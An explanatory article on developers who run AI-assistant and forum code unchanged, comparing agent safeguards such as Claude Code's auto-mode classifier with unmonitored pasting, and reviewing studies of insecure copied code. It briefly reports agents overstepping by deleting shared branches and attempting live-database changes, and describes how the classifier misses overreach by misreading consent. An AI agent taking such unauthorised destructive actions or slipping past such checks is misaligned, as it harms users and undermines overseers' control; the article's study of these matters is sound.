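# Developers who paste and run AI suggestions unchanged

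## What happens when a person runs an assistant's suggestion

An AI assistant is a language model that answers with text that a person can then use. Software developers ask assistants how to fix an error message, convert a file or free space on a full disk. The reply often includes a snippet, which is a short piece of code. Many developers copy the snippet and run it themselves without changing it, which is called verbatim copying.

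An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files itself. Companies that sell agents have put automatic checks around them because an agent's mistake can take effect without anyone typing it. Those checks cover only the agent's own actions, so they do not apply when a person copies text from a chat window and runs it.

Some snippets are shell commands, which are lines of text that a person types or pastes into a terminal, a window that takes written instructions instead of clicks. When the person presses Enter, the computer runs the command immediately, usually without asking for confirmation and with no way to undo it. A file deleted this way does not go to a recycle bin. A destructive command deletes, overwrites or exposes something in a way that is hard or impossible to undo.

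A command runs with the privileges of the account that runs it, which are the rights the operating system gives that account. An ordinary account can delete its own files but not the system's, while an administrator can delete nearly anything. On Linux and macOS, a person with the right password can run a single command with administrator rights by putting `sudo` in front of it. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal normally has the developer's privileges, unless it runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

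### One command

Suppose a developer looks after a web shop on a Linux server, and the disk is nearly full. Most of the space has gone to log files, in which the shop's software notes what it has been doing. The developer wants the old ones gone, and the model proposes this line:

`find /var/log/shop -name "*.log" -mtime +30 -delete`

The command searches `/var/log/shop` and every folder inside it for files whose names end in `.log` and that were last changed more than 30 days ago, then deletes them. The `find` program works through the conditions from left to right, so if `-delete` comes straight after the folder name, it deletes everything in the folder, whatever its name or age. Both versions contain the same words, so a reader who does not know the tool would have trouble telling which is safe.

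Even if the command deletes the logs correctly, running it can be a mistake, because the company may have to keep 90 days of logs for an auditor, or a colleague may still need them to trace a fault.

### When an agent runs it

The model's own judgement is the first thing that could stop the deletion. Before deleting anything, an agent can list the matching files, check how large they are, and ask the developer if something seems odd, but it can also get this wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code project. In another, an agent attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these mistakes to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help and went further than the user intended.

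Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because it is widely used. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, about 39% used it at work in May–July 2026, more than any other AI coding tool.

In its "auto mode", Claude Code reads and searches files without a check. It also edits files inside the project folder without one, because version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files, lets people review the edits later. Shell commands go to a classifier, a separate model call that allows or blocks them, unless the user has written a narrow rule that already permits them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the decision. A fast first stage gives a yes or no, and only the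 actions it flags go on to a slower stage with written reasoning.

The central test is whether the user authorised this particular action. If the developer had typed "delete the shop's logs older than 30 days", the `find` command would probably pass. If the request was "free up some disk space", a block is more likely, because the request is vague and the deletion is permanent. Similarly, Anthropic says that "clean up old branches" does not authorise a mass deletion of remote branches. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, perhaps compressing the logs. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

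In Anthropic's own tests of this check, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It also let through 17% of real actions in which an agent had overstepped, though the sample had only 52 of these. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the conversation as consent.

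The older check is the permission prompt, which requires a person to approve an agent's action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and that most of the 1,053 paid testers in one experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. New sessions on several of the company's plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026. But for its firmest blocks, which cover sending code or secrets outside, Anthropic tells people to switch out of auto mode or "run the command yourself".

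A sandbox would stop the deletion more crudely. If `/var/log/shop` lies outside the sandbox, the agent cannot access it, so it also cannot do the job until the developer grants access. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance for this reason.

Many users also weaken the checks. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode sets the broad rules aside, but a session with the checks off has little more protection than a user who pastes and runs a command by hand.

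An agent's log records the request, the command and the result in order, so someone can later work out what happened and why. Anthropic used such logs to study sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison was possible only because each log contained both the request and the command. The flagged sessions are not typical, so these are not rates for ordinary work.

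### When a person pastes it

Now the same developer asks the same question in a chat window and gets the same line back. The model can still add a warning, ask what the logs are for, or offer a version that lists the files without deleting them. But it has less information, because without tools it cannot look inside the folder, and all it has about the server is what the developer has typed. The company behind the assistant may screen chats for misuse, but tidying up log files is not misuse, and screening could not reveal whether an auditor needs them.

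The model has no further part once its answer is on the screen. The developer copies the command, pastes it into the terminal and presses Enter. No classifier compares the command with the request, and the terminal shows no permission prompt. The command runs in a sandbox only if the developer is already working in one, which isn't the case when someone is clearing a full disk on a real server.

Log folders often belong to the system, so the first attempt at deleting the logs can fail with "Permission denied". The usual fix is to put `sudo` in front and try again. This gets past the error, which was only about who owned the files, without anyone checking more carefully whether deleting them is wise.

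Security software on the machine offers less protection than people might expect, because it mainly detects known malicious programs and behaviour typical of intruders. Some products raise an alarm when somebody deletes system logs, since intruders do this to cover their tracks, but the alarm often comes after the files are gone. Most such software doesn't flag an administrator removing old logs with a standard tool, because this is ordinary maintenance.

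That leaves code review, in which a colleague reads a change before the team accepts it, and automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still behaves correctly. Both can catch a bad snippet that a developer has pasted into a project's files, but often only after the developer has run it, because developers commonly run new code on their own machines before sharing it. Neither covers the `find` command, which runs in the terminal and leaves nothing in the project for a colleague to read.

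### What "unmonitored" means

Calling the pasted command unmonitored means two things. First, its effects may be recorded, but the record usually doesn't include where the command came from. Second, nobody and nothing other than the developer examines the suggestion before it runs. Privileges and security software can still interfere, but they treat a pasted line exactly as they would treat one the developer had written from memory.

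| Record | What it holds | Link to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The question and the suggested command | Yes, but no sign of whether anyone ran it |
| Shell history, the terminal's list of past commands | The line itself, often without a time; the user can edit or switch off the list | None |
| Security software | Depending on the product, which program started, when, and under which account | None |
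| Version control | Changes to project files, with author and date | Only if the author mentions it |
| Agent log (agent route only) | Request, command and result | Yes |

Nothing automatically links a developer's chat history to their shell history. A determined investigator could match the lines, but only if both records still exist and the developer hands them over, and by then the damage has been done.

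In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of logs from the code editors of 800 developers, about 152 million events. They could count pastes that did not follow a copy inside the editor, which suggests that the text came from outside it, but they could not tell whether the source was an AI assistant, a forum or a colleague's email. Editor logs also would not record a paste into a separate terminal window.

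### The person as safeguard, or as messenger

How much it matters that a person runs the suggestion depends on what that person adds. On one view, the developer is the best check available because they know whether the server is live or a test machine, whether last night's backup worked and who might still want the logs. They are also responsible for the result, which gives them a reason to check the suggestion before running it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers, one of whom described treating the AI as a slightly junior colleague whom he trusts, "but not 100%". He reads through its code, following the function calls and the handling of inputs, before running it on his own machine. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when those actions change important live systems.

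On the other view, the person merely passes the text along. Another engineer in the same study complained of people who are "just blindly accepting the code". A third admitted to having become lazy with AI tools and no longer reading line by line. When Bappy and colleagues watched 14 of the engineers do a coding task with AI help, two caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that the generated code took a user's identity from the incoming request, which let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other twelve either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

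That result deserves some caution because the sample was small, the engineers were using an agent in a terminal rather than a chat window, and nothing was at stake. One engineer said he would not have been satisfied with the same output in his job. The study is therefore evidence about how closely people read AI-written code, and only indirectly about what they paste.

How much consent a paste shows depends on whether the developer understood the command. This matters because Anthropic's classifier mostly goes wrong over consent, and a paste looks like the clearest consent possible: the developer picked out the line, moved it and pressed Enter. If the developer understood what `-delete` would do in that folder, this is better authorisation than any classifier could infer from a conversation. Otherwise, it is little better than a reflexive click on "approve". Pasting takes more effort than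 clicking and may involve some reading, but the 97% approval rate for prompts cannot settle this, since it measures clicks. People also give some decisions more attention than others. Anthropic found that the users who approve nearly all permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code puts before them.

Both views can be true of the same developer. Several engineers told Bappy and colleagues that they review code bound for customers more strictly than internal or experimental work. Clearing out old logs feels like internal work, even though it happens on the live server.

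### How much developers still copy from chats

The large developer surveys cover which tools people use but not what they paste, so estimates of how much they copy have to rely on indirect figures.

Developers pasted and ran other people's code before they had AI assistants. Stack Overflow (2021), a question-and-answer site for programmers, counted 40,623,987 copies by its visitors between March 26 and April 9, 2021. One visitor in four copied something within five minutes of opening a question, and people copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text. The site did not capture the copied text and could not tell what anyone did with it afterwards.

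Sergeyuk and colleagues studied editor logs from October 2022, shortly before chat assistants arrived, to September 2024. Pastes from outside the editor rose by about one a month for developers who had taken up its built-in AI assistant and by 0.4 a month for those who never used it. The difference is small, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused it, but it counts against the idea that an assistant inside the editor makes copying from outside unnecessary.

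Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that by mid-2025 chatbots were the most common way to use AI, with 55% of respondents using them and 41% using AI through their code editor. About 44% discussed coding tasks with an AI at least once a day. Most (61%) had never used an agent mode, in which the AI works largely unsupervised.

That last figure went out of date quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025, and that overall use was 59%. JetBrains found much higher use in May–July 2026, with 90% of professional developers using coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Part of the gap is probably because JetBrains counted only people in programming roles, while Stack Overflow's respondents also included executives, students and academics. Either way,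 agents now run many commands that a person would have pasted in 2024.

Chatbots have become less important for coding, but developers still use them. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) has the most recent figures, from a January 2026 survey of over 10,000 developers. For coding tasks at work, 28% used the ChatGPT chatbot, 8% used Gemini and 7% used Claude's chatbot. One person can use several, so the share using at least one of the three is between 28% and 43%. In the same survey, 90% regularly used some AI tool for coding and 74% had adopted a specialised one, which suggests that around 16% relied on general chatbots alone. These figures don't show how many developers pasted an answer unchanged, and JetBrains did not repeat the chatbot figures in its summer report.

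By the summer, only about 10% of developers were not using an agent every week, so if chatbot use has stayed near its January level, most people who paste from chats must also use agents. The commands they paste from a chat skip the classifier or approval prompt that their agent's commands go through.

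## How insecure code spread from programming forums

Forums are the best-measured case of verbatim code copying because their posts are public, as is much of the software that developers build with them. Chats with an AI assistant are private, so outsiders cannot trace where a pasted answer ends up. Most of the research on forums covers Stack Overflow in the years before chat assistants.

### From forum posts to Android apps

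In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) measured how much insecure code from the site had ended up in Android apps. They took a March 2016 copy of all the site's posts and kept the 819,000 questions about Android, with their nearly 1.2 million answers. From these they extracted 3,834 different snippets that called a security library (ready-made code for tasks such as encrypting data or setting up a secure connection). About two-thirds of the snippets came from questions.

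Two reviewers then labelled each of the 1,360 snippets that came from answers as secure or insecure, and a third person settled disagreements. They called code insecure only if it was definitely vulnerable, for instance because it used a broken encryption method or had the secret key written into it. Code that fell short of best practice but wasn't definitely vulnerable counted as secure. The reviewers found 420 insecure snippets.

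The researchers used these labels to train a classifier, which marked 1,161 snippets in the full set (30%) as insecure. In its best test run, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones, so its count is more likely too low than too high.

In the last step, the researchers searched for the snippets in 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play, Android's app store. Because the store distributes apps in compiled form, they turned both snippets and apps into graphs of how data passes from one instruction to the next, and compared those instead of the text. They counted a match if the graphs were at least 91% similar and the app contained all of the snippet's fixed values and calls to security functions. Renaming variables or reordering lines would not hide a match.

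| Apps containing | Number | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Any security-related snippet | 200,672 | 15.4% |
| At least one insecure snippet | 196,403 | 15.0% |
| The most common insecure snippet | 180,388 | 13.8% |
| Any other insecure snippet | 43,941 | 3.4% |
| A secure security-related snippet | 73,839 | 5.7% |

The study's best-known figure is that 97.9% of the apps with a security-related snippet (196,403 of 200,672) had an insecure one, although 70% of the snippets themselves were secure. The figure is so high because one insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps. Of those, 27,926 also had other insecure snippets, and another 16,015 apps had only those other snippets. Without that one snippet, 43,941 apps would contain insecure code, fewer than the 73,839 containing secure code.

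The snippet disables the check an app makes on a server's identity. When the app opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, and a component called a trust manager checks it. If the certificate is faulty, as it often is on a test server, the connection fails with an error. The snippet replaces the trust manager with an empty one that accepts any certificate. The error goes away and the app works, but anyone who controls the network can now pose as the server and read what the app sends.

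### What a match proves

A match shows that an app contains code equivalent to a snippet, but not that anyone copied it from Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the code in both the post and the app could have come from a third source. They still think the forum was the likely source, because it was the most popular site of its kind and snippets with more views turned up in more apps. However, a common problem could produce the same correlation, since many people would view the post and many others would write the same few lines themselves.

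This doubt is greatest for the empty trust manager. Its methods do nothing, so the researchers had no data flow to compare and had to match it by the names of its three methods. Java prescribes those names, so an empty trust manager would also match if its developer had never visited the forum.

Far more apps matched a snippet from a question (198,347) than one from an answer (40,786). Fischer and colleagues had trained their classifier on answers alone because they assumed that people were more likely to copy those. Someone who posts code in a question usually has it in their own project already, so much of the code matched to questions was probably in circulation before it reached the forum.

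The study also counts apps rather than acts of copying. If a popular advertising library contained the snippet, every app that included the library would match, even though only one developer had pasted it.

An app that accepts any certificate is unsafe wherever its code came from. The study is therefore strong evidence that such code was common, but weaker evidence that the forum was its source.

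### When researchers chose the source

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking For*, tested whether the forum itself makes a difference by controlling what developers could read. They gave 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, security and privacy tasks to complete in limited time. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only books, and the fourth anything they liked.

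The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the groups with documentation or books, but the documentation group produced significantly less working code than the Stack Overflow group. Developers with a deadline have a reason to prefer the forum, because they notice at once when code doesn't work, while a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

The researchers also read the 139 forum threads that participants had opened. Only 25% were helpful for the tasks, and only 17% contained secure snippets. Participants who pasted from these threads had few good options, so choosing more carefully would have helped only to a limited extent.

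The app study could not rule out that careless developers prefer forums and would write insecure apps whatever they read. This experiment addresses that problem because the researchers decided which sources each participant could use. The groups were small, averaging 13 or 14 people, and most developers mix their sources in practice. Still, when Acar and colleagues analysed 200,000 apps from Google Play, they found many of the same mistakes their participants had made.

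### Why readers could not tell good answers from bad

Stack Overflow readers can judge an answer by its votes, whether the person who asked the question accepted it, and how many reputation points its writer has earned from other people's votes. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) checked whether these clues separated secure from insecure answers about Java. They concentrated on code that appeared in more than one place on the site and labelled it by hand. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones, so 45% were insecure, rising to 70% among answers about secure connections.

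Acceptance did not indicate whether an answer was secure. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (again 45%) were insecure. Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones, 14 against 5, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because a few very popular posts pulled up the average. The safest reading is that votes did not indicate security either way. Reputation was at best a slightly better guide. Of 208 answers from users with at least 20,000 points, whom the site calls trusted users, 34% were insecure.

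Insecure answers may have earned votes because they solved people's immediate problem. An empty trust manager, for example, removes the certificate error. Chen and colleagues found 32 near-identical copies of such code in different answers. The people asking had accepted 13 of them, and for 25, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger. Some other answers recommended methods that researchers later broke, but kept their votes from earlier years.

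Reading the code closely would not have helped many people either. The same highly rated user suggested `AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding` to one person and `AES/CFB/NoPadding` to another, because they had asked for different modes of encryption. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the original remain visible. The user didn't mention this. Readers can easily see that the two suggestions differ, but as with the position of `-delete` in the `find` command, it is hard to interpret the difference without already knowing the tool.

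Other users sometimes left comments pointing out a flaw in a snippet. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with such a warning turned up in more apps than those without one. Popular posts attract both more copying and more warnings, and some warnings may have come after the code had been copied, so the finding doesn't show that warnings encourage copying. But a warning in the comments was evidently not enough to keep a snippet out of apps, and Fischer later tested more prominent warnings.

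### What the developers said

Bai, Akgul and Mazurek (2019), in *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums*, asked developers why they had reused insecure code. They collected Stack Overflow answers with well-known encryption mistakes and searched for close copies on GitHub, a site where developers publish their projects. They then sent 2,257 survey invitations to the developers responsible, without mentioning security. They received 133 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents.

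When asked how they judge code from forums, 54 of 104 respondents said they relied on their own assessment, such as checking that the code was well written, working through its logic or writing tests for it. Another 16 looked at votes, comments or similar feedback, which Chen's results suggest would not have helped. Twenty cared only whether the code worked. One wrote, "I try them out, if they work, I use them."

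The interviews suggest that people checked less than they claimed. Twelve interviewees had used forums for the project in question, and eight of them had not considered security when they did. One interviewee called direct copying "monkey behavior" and a problem of junior programmers, but described his own approach to the flawed code as "Just take, use, and go on."

Some of the 15 developers said they did not know enough about security to judge the code, while others trusted their own skills, which had not been enough in these projects. A few thought security should be the job of a specialist team or an outside service. Seven said the flaw did not matter in their project, for instance because few people used it. Nobody had told any of them about the problem before the interview, and 11 left the code as it was afterwards.

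The study had no comparison group of developers who reuse forum code safely, so it cannot show which of these habits lead to insecure code. Only about 6% of the invitations led to a completed survey, and people who had just learned of a mistake had reason to play it down. Still, the survey suggests that developers are not simply unaware of the risk. Most respondents knew they should check forum code, but many could not do it well or did not think it was worth the effort.

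### Why a corrected answer does not repair the copies

Users can correct mistakes in Stack Overflow answers by editing them. Jallow's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Impact of Knowledge-Sharing Platforms on Software Security and Academic Research*, examined whether such corrections reach people who have already copied the code. The study compared the edit histories of 1.5 million snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. It found 2,405 outdated snippet versions in 2,109 projects. Users had since edited the originals on Stack Overflow, but the study found no sign that any project had ever picked up a change.

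Most of these changes were unrelated to security. Jallow confirmed by hand that 43 projects lacked a fix for a bug or vulnerability. He considers this a minimum because the search could only find problems that someone mentioned in a comment or an edit note. As in the app study, a match does not prove copying, but 13 of the 43 projects credited Stack Overflow.

In one case, a 2009 answer gave Java code for handling XML, a common format for structured data. In January 2012, a developer added a version of it to Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine project. Years later, a commenter pointed out that an attacker could use the code to read confidential data, and a user corrected the answer in March 2021. The project still contained the vulnerable version when Jallow examined it.

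Jallow traced 29 cases in which a project contained a vulnerable snippet and a comment on the forum described the flaw. In 17 of them, the developer had added the code before the comment was posted, by an average of 1,060 days. Reading the comments before copying could have prevented only the other 12, where the warning was already there.

Code from a library is easier to repair, because the project records which version it uses and tools can alert the developer when a fix comes out. Pasted code has no such link to its source, but developers may still fix it if somebody tells them about the problem. Jallow contacted the maintainers of all 43 projects, and 33 fixed it. Bai and colleagues got a much weaker response from their interviewees, probably because many of them had built something small for themselves or their colleagues, whereas the 43 projects were popular and actively maintained.

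Corrections were also rare on the forum itself. Jallow could trace 2,370 of the snippets that Fischer and colleagues had labelled in 2016, and 687 of those were insecure. By September 2023, users had fixed nine of the insecure ones.

### When copying made code safer

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) studied password storage with 40 computer science students in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*. According to Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, every participant who pasted code submitted a secure solution, which contradicts the earlier research on forums. The Register (2019) also reported that all the secure solutions came from participants who had pasted code. If both accounts are right, the participants who pasted code were exactly those who submitted secure solutions.

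The task itself probably explains much of this. Storing passwords safely means scrambling them with a suitable one-way function, so that a thief who steals the database cannot read them. The easiest mistake is to leave this step out, which requires no copying. In an earlier study of 20 students by the same group, everyone who had not been told to think about security stored the passwords as plain text, as Yardim and colleagues note. So the students who pasted code were probably those who had already decided to protect the passwords and looked for a way to do it. If so, their decision to look mattered at least as much as the pasting.

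The Register reports that in a follow-up with freelance developers, 16 submitted code from the internet. Some of the freelancers used Base64 to protect passwords, although it only rewrites data in a different set of characters and anyone can reverse it.

Still, the result suggests that copying is not harmful in itself. With certificates, the quickest working snippet removes the protection, so a developer who tests only whether the app connects will keep it. With passwords, the copied code adds protection that the developer might otherwise have left out or built badly. Copied code carries over the strengths and flaws of its source, and whether a quick test favours the safe version depends on the task.

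Security specialists generally recommend using existing libraries for security code, because libraries that experts have tested contain fewer mistakes than a first attempt. Telling developers to write everything themselves would therefore be poor advice, particularly for encryption. Two of the people Bai and colleagues interviewed still preferred to write their own security code, one because he thought it was safer.

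The quality of forum code also varies by subject and over time. When Jallow repeated an older analysis of Python questions on Stack Overflow with data from four years later, the share with at least one insecure answer had fallen from 18.1% to 4.9%. In a similar comparison for C and C++, the number of snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, much faster than the total number of snippets, although part of the increase may come from a newer version of the scanning tool. A figure for Android code in 2016 is therefore a poor guide to forum code in general, and an even poorer one to code written by an AI assistant.

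Developers who paste an AI assistant's code unchanged are doing what others did with code from forums. This could be an improvement if the assistant's code is safer than the forum's. But the assistant's answers have no public comments where someone could point out a flaw years later, and a better model doesn't fix code already pasted from an earlier one.

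## Is code written with an AI assistant less secure?

A model can suggest insecure code without making anyone's software less secure, because developers edit or reject some suggestions and also make their own mistakes. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) therefore separates the claim that assistants generate insecure code from the claim that developers who use them ship more of it. Testing the second claim requires comparing two similar groups of people, one with an assistant and one without.

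Study results are mixed. In an experiment with a 2022 model, people who had the assistant wrote less secure code. Two other studies, one with a model of the same generation and one published in 2026, found little difference. A fourth found that telling developers to write secure code affected security much more than telling them to use AI.

### When the assistant made code less secure

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Most were university students, and 15% wrote code professionally. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant running a 2022 version of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, and 14 to work without it. Both groups could search the web, and everyone knew the problems were "security-related". People with the assistant typed requests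 in a separate window and could copy the answers into their code, much as developers now do with a chat assistant.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
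| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant's typical mistakes were hard to spot by running the code. For the folder task, its code often checked only that a file's path began with `/safedir`. A path such as `/safedir/../private` passes that check but leads out of the folder. For the database task, its code often put the user's input straight into the database command, so an attacker could type a command instead of a name. One participant copied such an answer into the editor unchanged. Another received code for signing messages that lacked a line, worked out from the error message what was missing, tested that the code ran and submitted it, but the code was insecure.

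The evidence is weaker than the table suggests because the group without the assistant was so small that 21% of it is three people. When Perry and colleagues analysed all five tasks together and allowed for experience and security training, the difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper is also inconsistent about how many people in the group without the assistant wrote code open to this attack in the database task. The figure is 7% in the text but 21% in the table, and the significant difference the paper reports fits only the lower figure.

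However, the gap remains when only working answers are counted. On the four Python and JavaScript tasks, the percentages work out to 18 secure answers out of 72 working ones with the assistant, and 18 out of 34 without it.

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Within the assistant group, people who trusted it more tended to give less secure answers. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0, and people with secure answers rated theirs at 1.5.

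On the database task in Perry and colleagues' study, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's answers verbatim into their editor, compared with 7% for those with experience. Of the secure answers, 87% had needed significant edits to what the assistant produced. This suggests that people who used this model's answers unchanged seldom ended up with secure code. It doesn't prove that editing made the code safe, since people who know about security probably edit more and would also write safer code without help.

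### When it made little difference

Earlier research had found security bugs in 40% of the suggestions that GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, made in security-relevant situations. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) therefore had good reason to expect harm from AI assistance in their study, *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker take control of a program. Half the students had an assistant that ran a smaller Codex model and completed their code as they typed. Everyone had two weeks and could use the web. Three of the researchers read every submission without knowing which group it came from.

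The result depends on how bugs are counted. The students with the assistant had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line of code, but slightly more per working function (2.24 against 2.14). They also finished more functions, so their working code contained 278 severe bugs in total, compared with 180 in the other group's. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 10% in severe bugs per line. Their statistical test ruled out a larger increase for code that compiled, but narrowly failed to rule it out for code that also passed the basic tests.

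They also traced where the bugs came from. People in the group with the assistant had written 60% of the code and 63% of the bugs themselves, so the assistant's suggestions were about as buggy as the code they typed. Looking back in 2026, Sandoval warned that C "punishes everyone", which makes a difference between the groups harder to see because both make many mistakes. He also pointed out that code can be no worse than the other group's and still be unsafe.

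*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional developers with a newer model. Each completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot running OpenAI's GPT-4o and one without any AI. The first task was to open a secure connection to a server. The second was to count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a system that gives an app limited access to an account without revealing the password. All participants could use the web and knew that the researchers would judge their code on both function and security.

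Copilot helped developers get the code working. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the 44 developers produced a fully secure solution to either task. On the connection task, 18 of 22 with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol, and nobody checked that the server's name matched its certificate.

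Only three developers wrote code that accepted any certificate, and one of them used Copilot. This mistake, common in Fischer's Android apps, was probably rare here because the researchers had already installed the server's certificate on each machine. The safe default therefore worked without an error, so developers had no reason to turn it off.

Although the developers knew that security counted, only seven mentioned it in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail code, received several recommendations and stopped without acting on them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still contained all three mistakes that the researchers found on the connection task. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot fixed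 the most serious one, which was accepting any certificate.

Mousavi and colleagues then asked Copilot for a security review at the end of 38 saved chats. It corrected 13 of the 14 problems with protocol versions and 42% of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it gave general advice about storing secrets but did not mention three other protections that every solution lacked.

Most developers did not realise that their solutions were insecure. Only three of the 44 said their solution was insecure for the task they did with Copilot, and eight said so for the task they did without it. That difference is consistent with the overconfidence in Perry's experiment, but it was not statistically significant.

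### When someone asked for security

Yardim and colleagues asked 21 computer science students and 80 freelance developers to finish a registration page that stores users' passwords. They randomly divided each sample into four groups. The first received no extra instruction, the second was told "Please use an AI Tool of your choice", the third was told to make sure the password was stored securely, and the fourth received both instructions. The students took part from August to November 2023 and the freelancers from February to June 2024, so the assistants they used are now more than two years old.

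The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7. A safe system stores only the scrambled form of the password, called a hash. It also adds a salt, which is extra data that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. A solution earns one point for each of the following:

- hashing the password
- adding a salt
- choosing the salt at random
- making the salt at least 32 bits long
- producing a hash of at least 160 bits
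- repeating the calculation often enough to slow down guessing (with half a point for fewer repetitions in some cases)
- using a function that needs a lot of memory, which makes guessing on a large scale expensive

For example, a developer who runs SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash function, once and without a salt gets 2 points, one for hashing and one for length. A developer who uses bcrypt, a function designed for passwords, with its usual settings gets 6 points, missing only the one for memory. Yardim and colleagues consider a score of 6 the industry standard.

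| Instruction to the freelancers | Plaintext at first | Mean first score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 of 20 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 of 20 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

In total, 41 of the 80 freelancers stored passwords as plain text in their first submission. (The paper's text gives seven for the last group, but its tables list six, which fits the total.) The researchers asked all 41 to revise their work. Six, who had only encoded the passwords in Base64, declined, and the final scores include the revisions of the other 35.

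Both groups given a security instruction initially scored significantly higher than both groups without one. Most developers could evidently store passwords with some protection, but did so only when asked.

The drop from 1.3 to 0.3 was not statistically significant and rests on very few people, so it does not show that AI did harm. Four freelancers without instructions scored 6 each, and two of those told to use AI scored 2 and 4. Nearly everyone else in these two groups scored zero. The groups also didn't separate AI users from non-users. Seven of the 20 without instructions used AI, and five of the 20 told to use it did not.

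Yardim and colleagues also compared people by whether they had used AI. In the group told both to use AI and to store passwords securely, the 13 who used it averaged 4.6 on their first submission and the seven who did not averaged 0.9. The researchers conclude that AI improves security when developers also receive a security instruction. But these seven had already ignored the instruction to use AI, and some may have paid as little attention to the one about security. In the group told only to store passwords securely, who could choose whether to use AI, the averages were much closer, at 4.2 with AI and 3.7 without.

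The same caution applies to a comparison with a study from before AI assistants were common. Freelancers in that study averaged 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one, compared with 1.3 and 4.0 in the newer study. Yardim and colleagues credit AI with the improvement. But in the newer study, three of the four people who scored above zero without the instruction had not used AI, and those who received the instruction but didn't use AI still averaged twice the earlier 1.8. Differences between the two freelance platforms, or better general knowledge of password storage, could account for much of the change.

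The student sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, and none of the students without instructions got their program to store anything. But the screen recordings show how a student can be offered secure code and still end up with something less secure. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to one student and supplied the code, but the student could not install the necessary library and asked how to hash a password without one. ChatGPT then suggested SHA-256 without a salt, and the student's solution using it scored 2 points. Another student who wanted to avoid libraries asked specifically for a random salt and pasted a solution that scored 5. A third pasted ChatGPT's bcrypt code without knowing what a salt was and scored 6.

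A fourth student, who had been told only to use AI, got several suggestions that included bcrypt and adopted all of them except bcrypt. Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust AI suggestions about security, but only two checked every snippet before using it.

### Why the results differ

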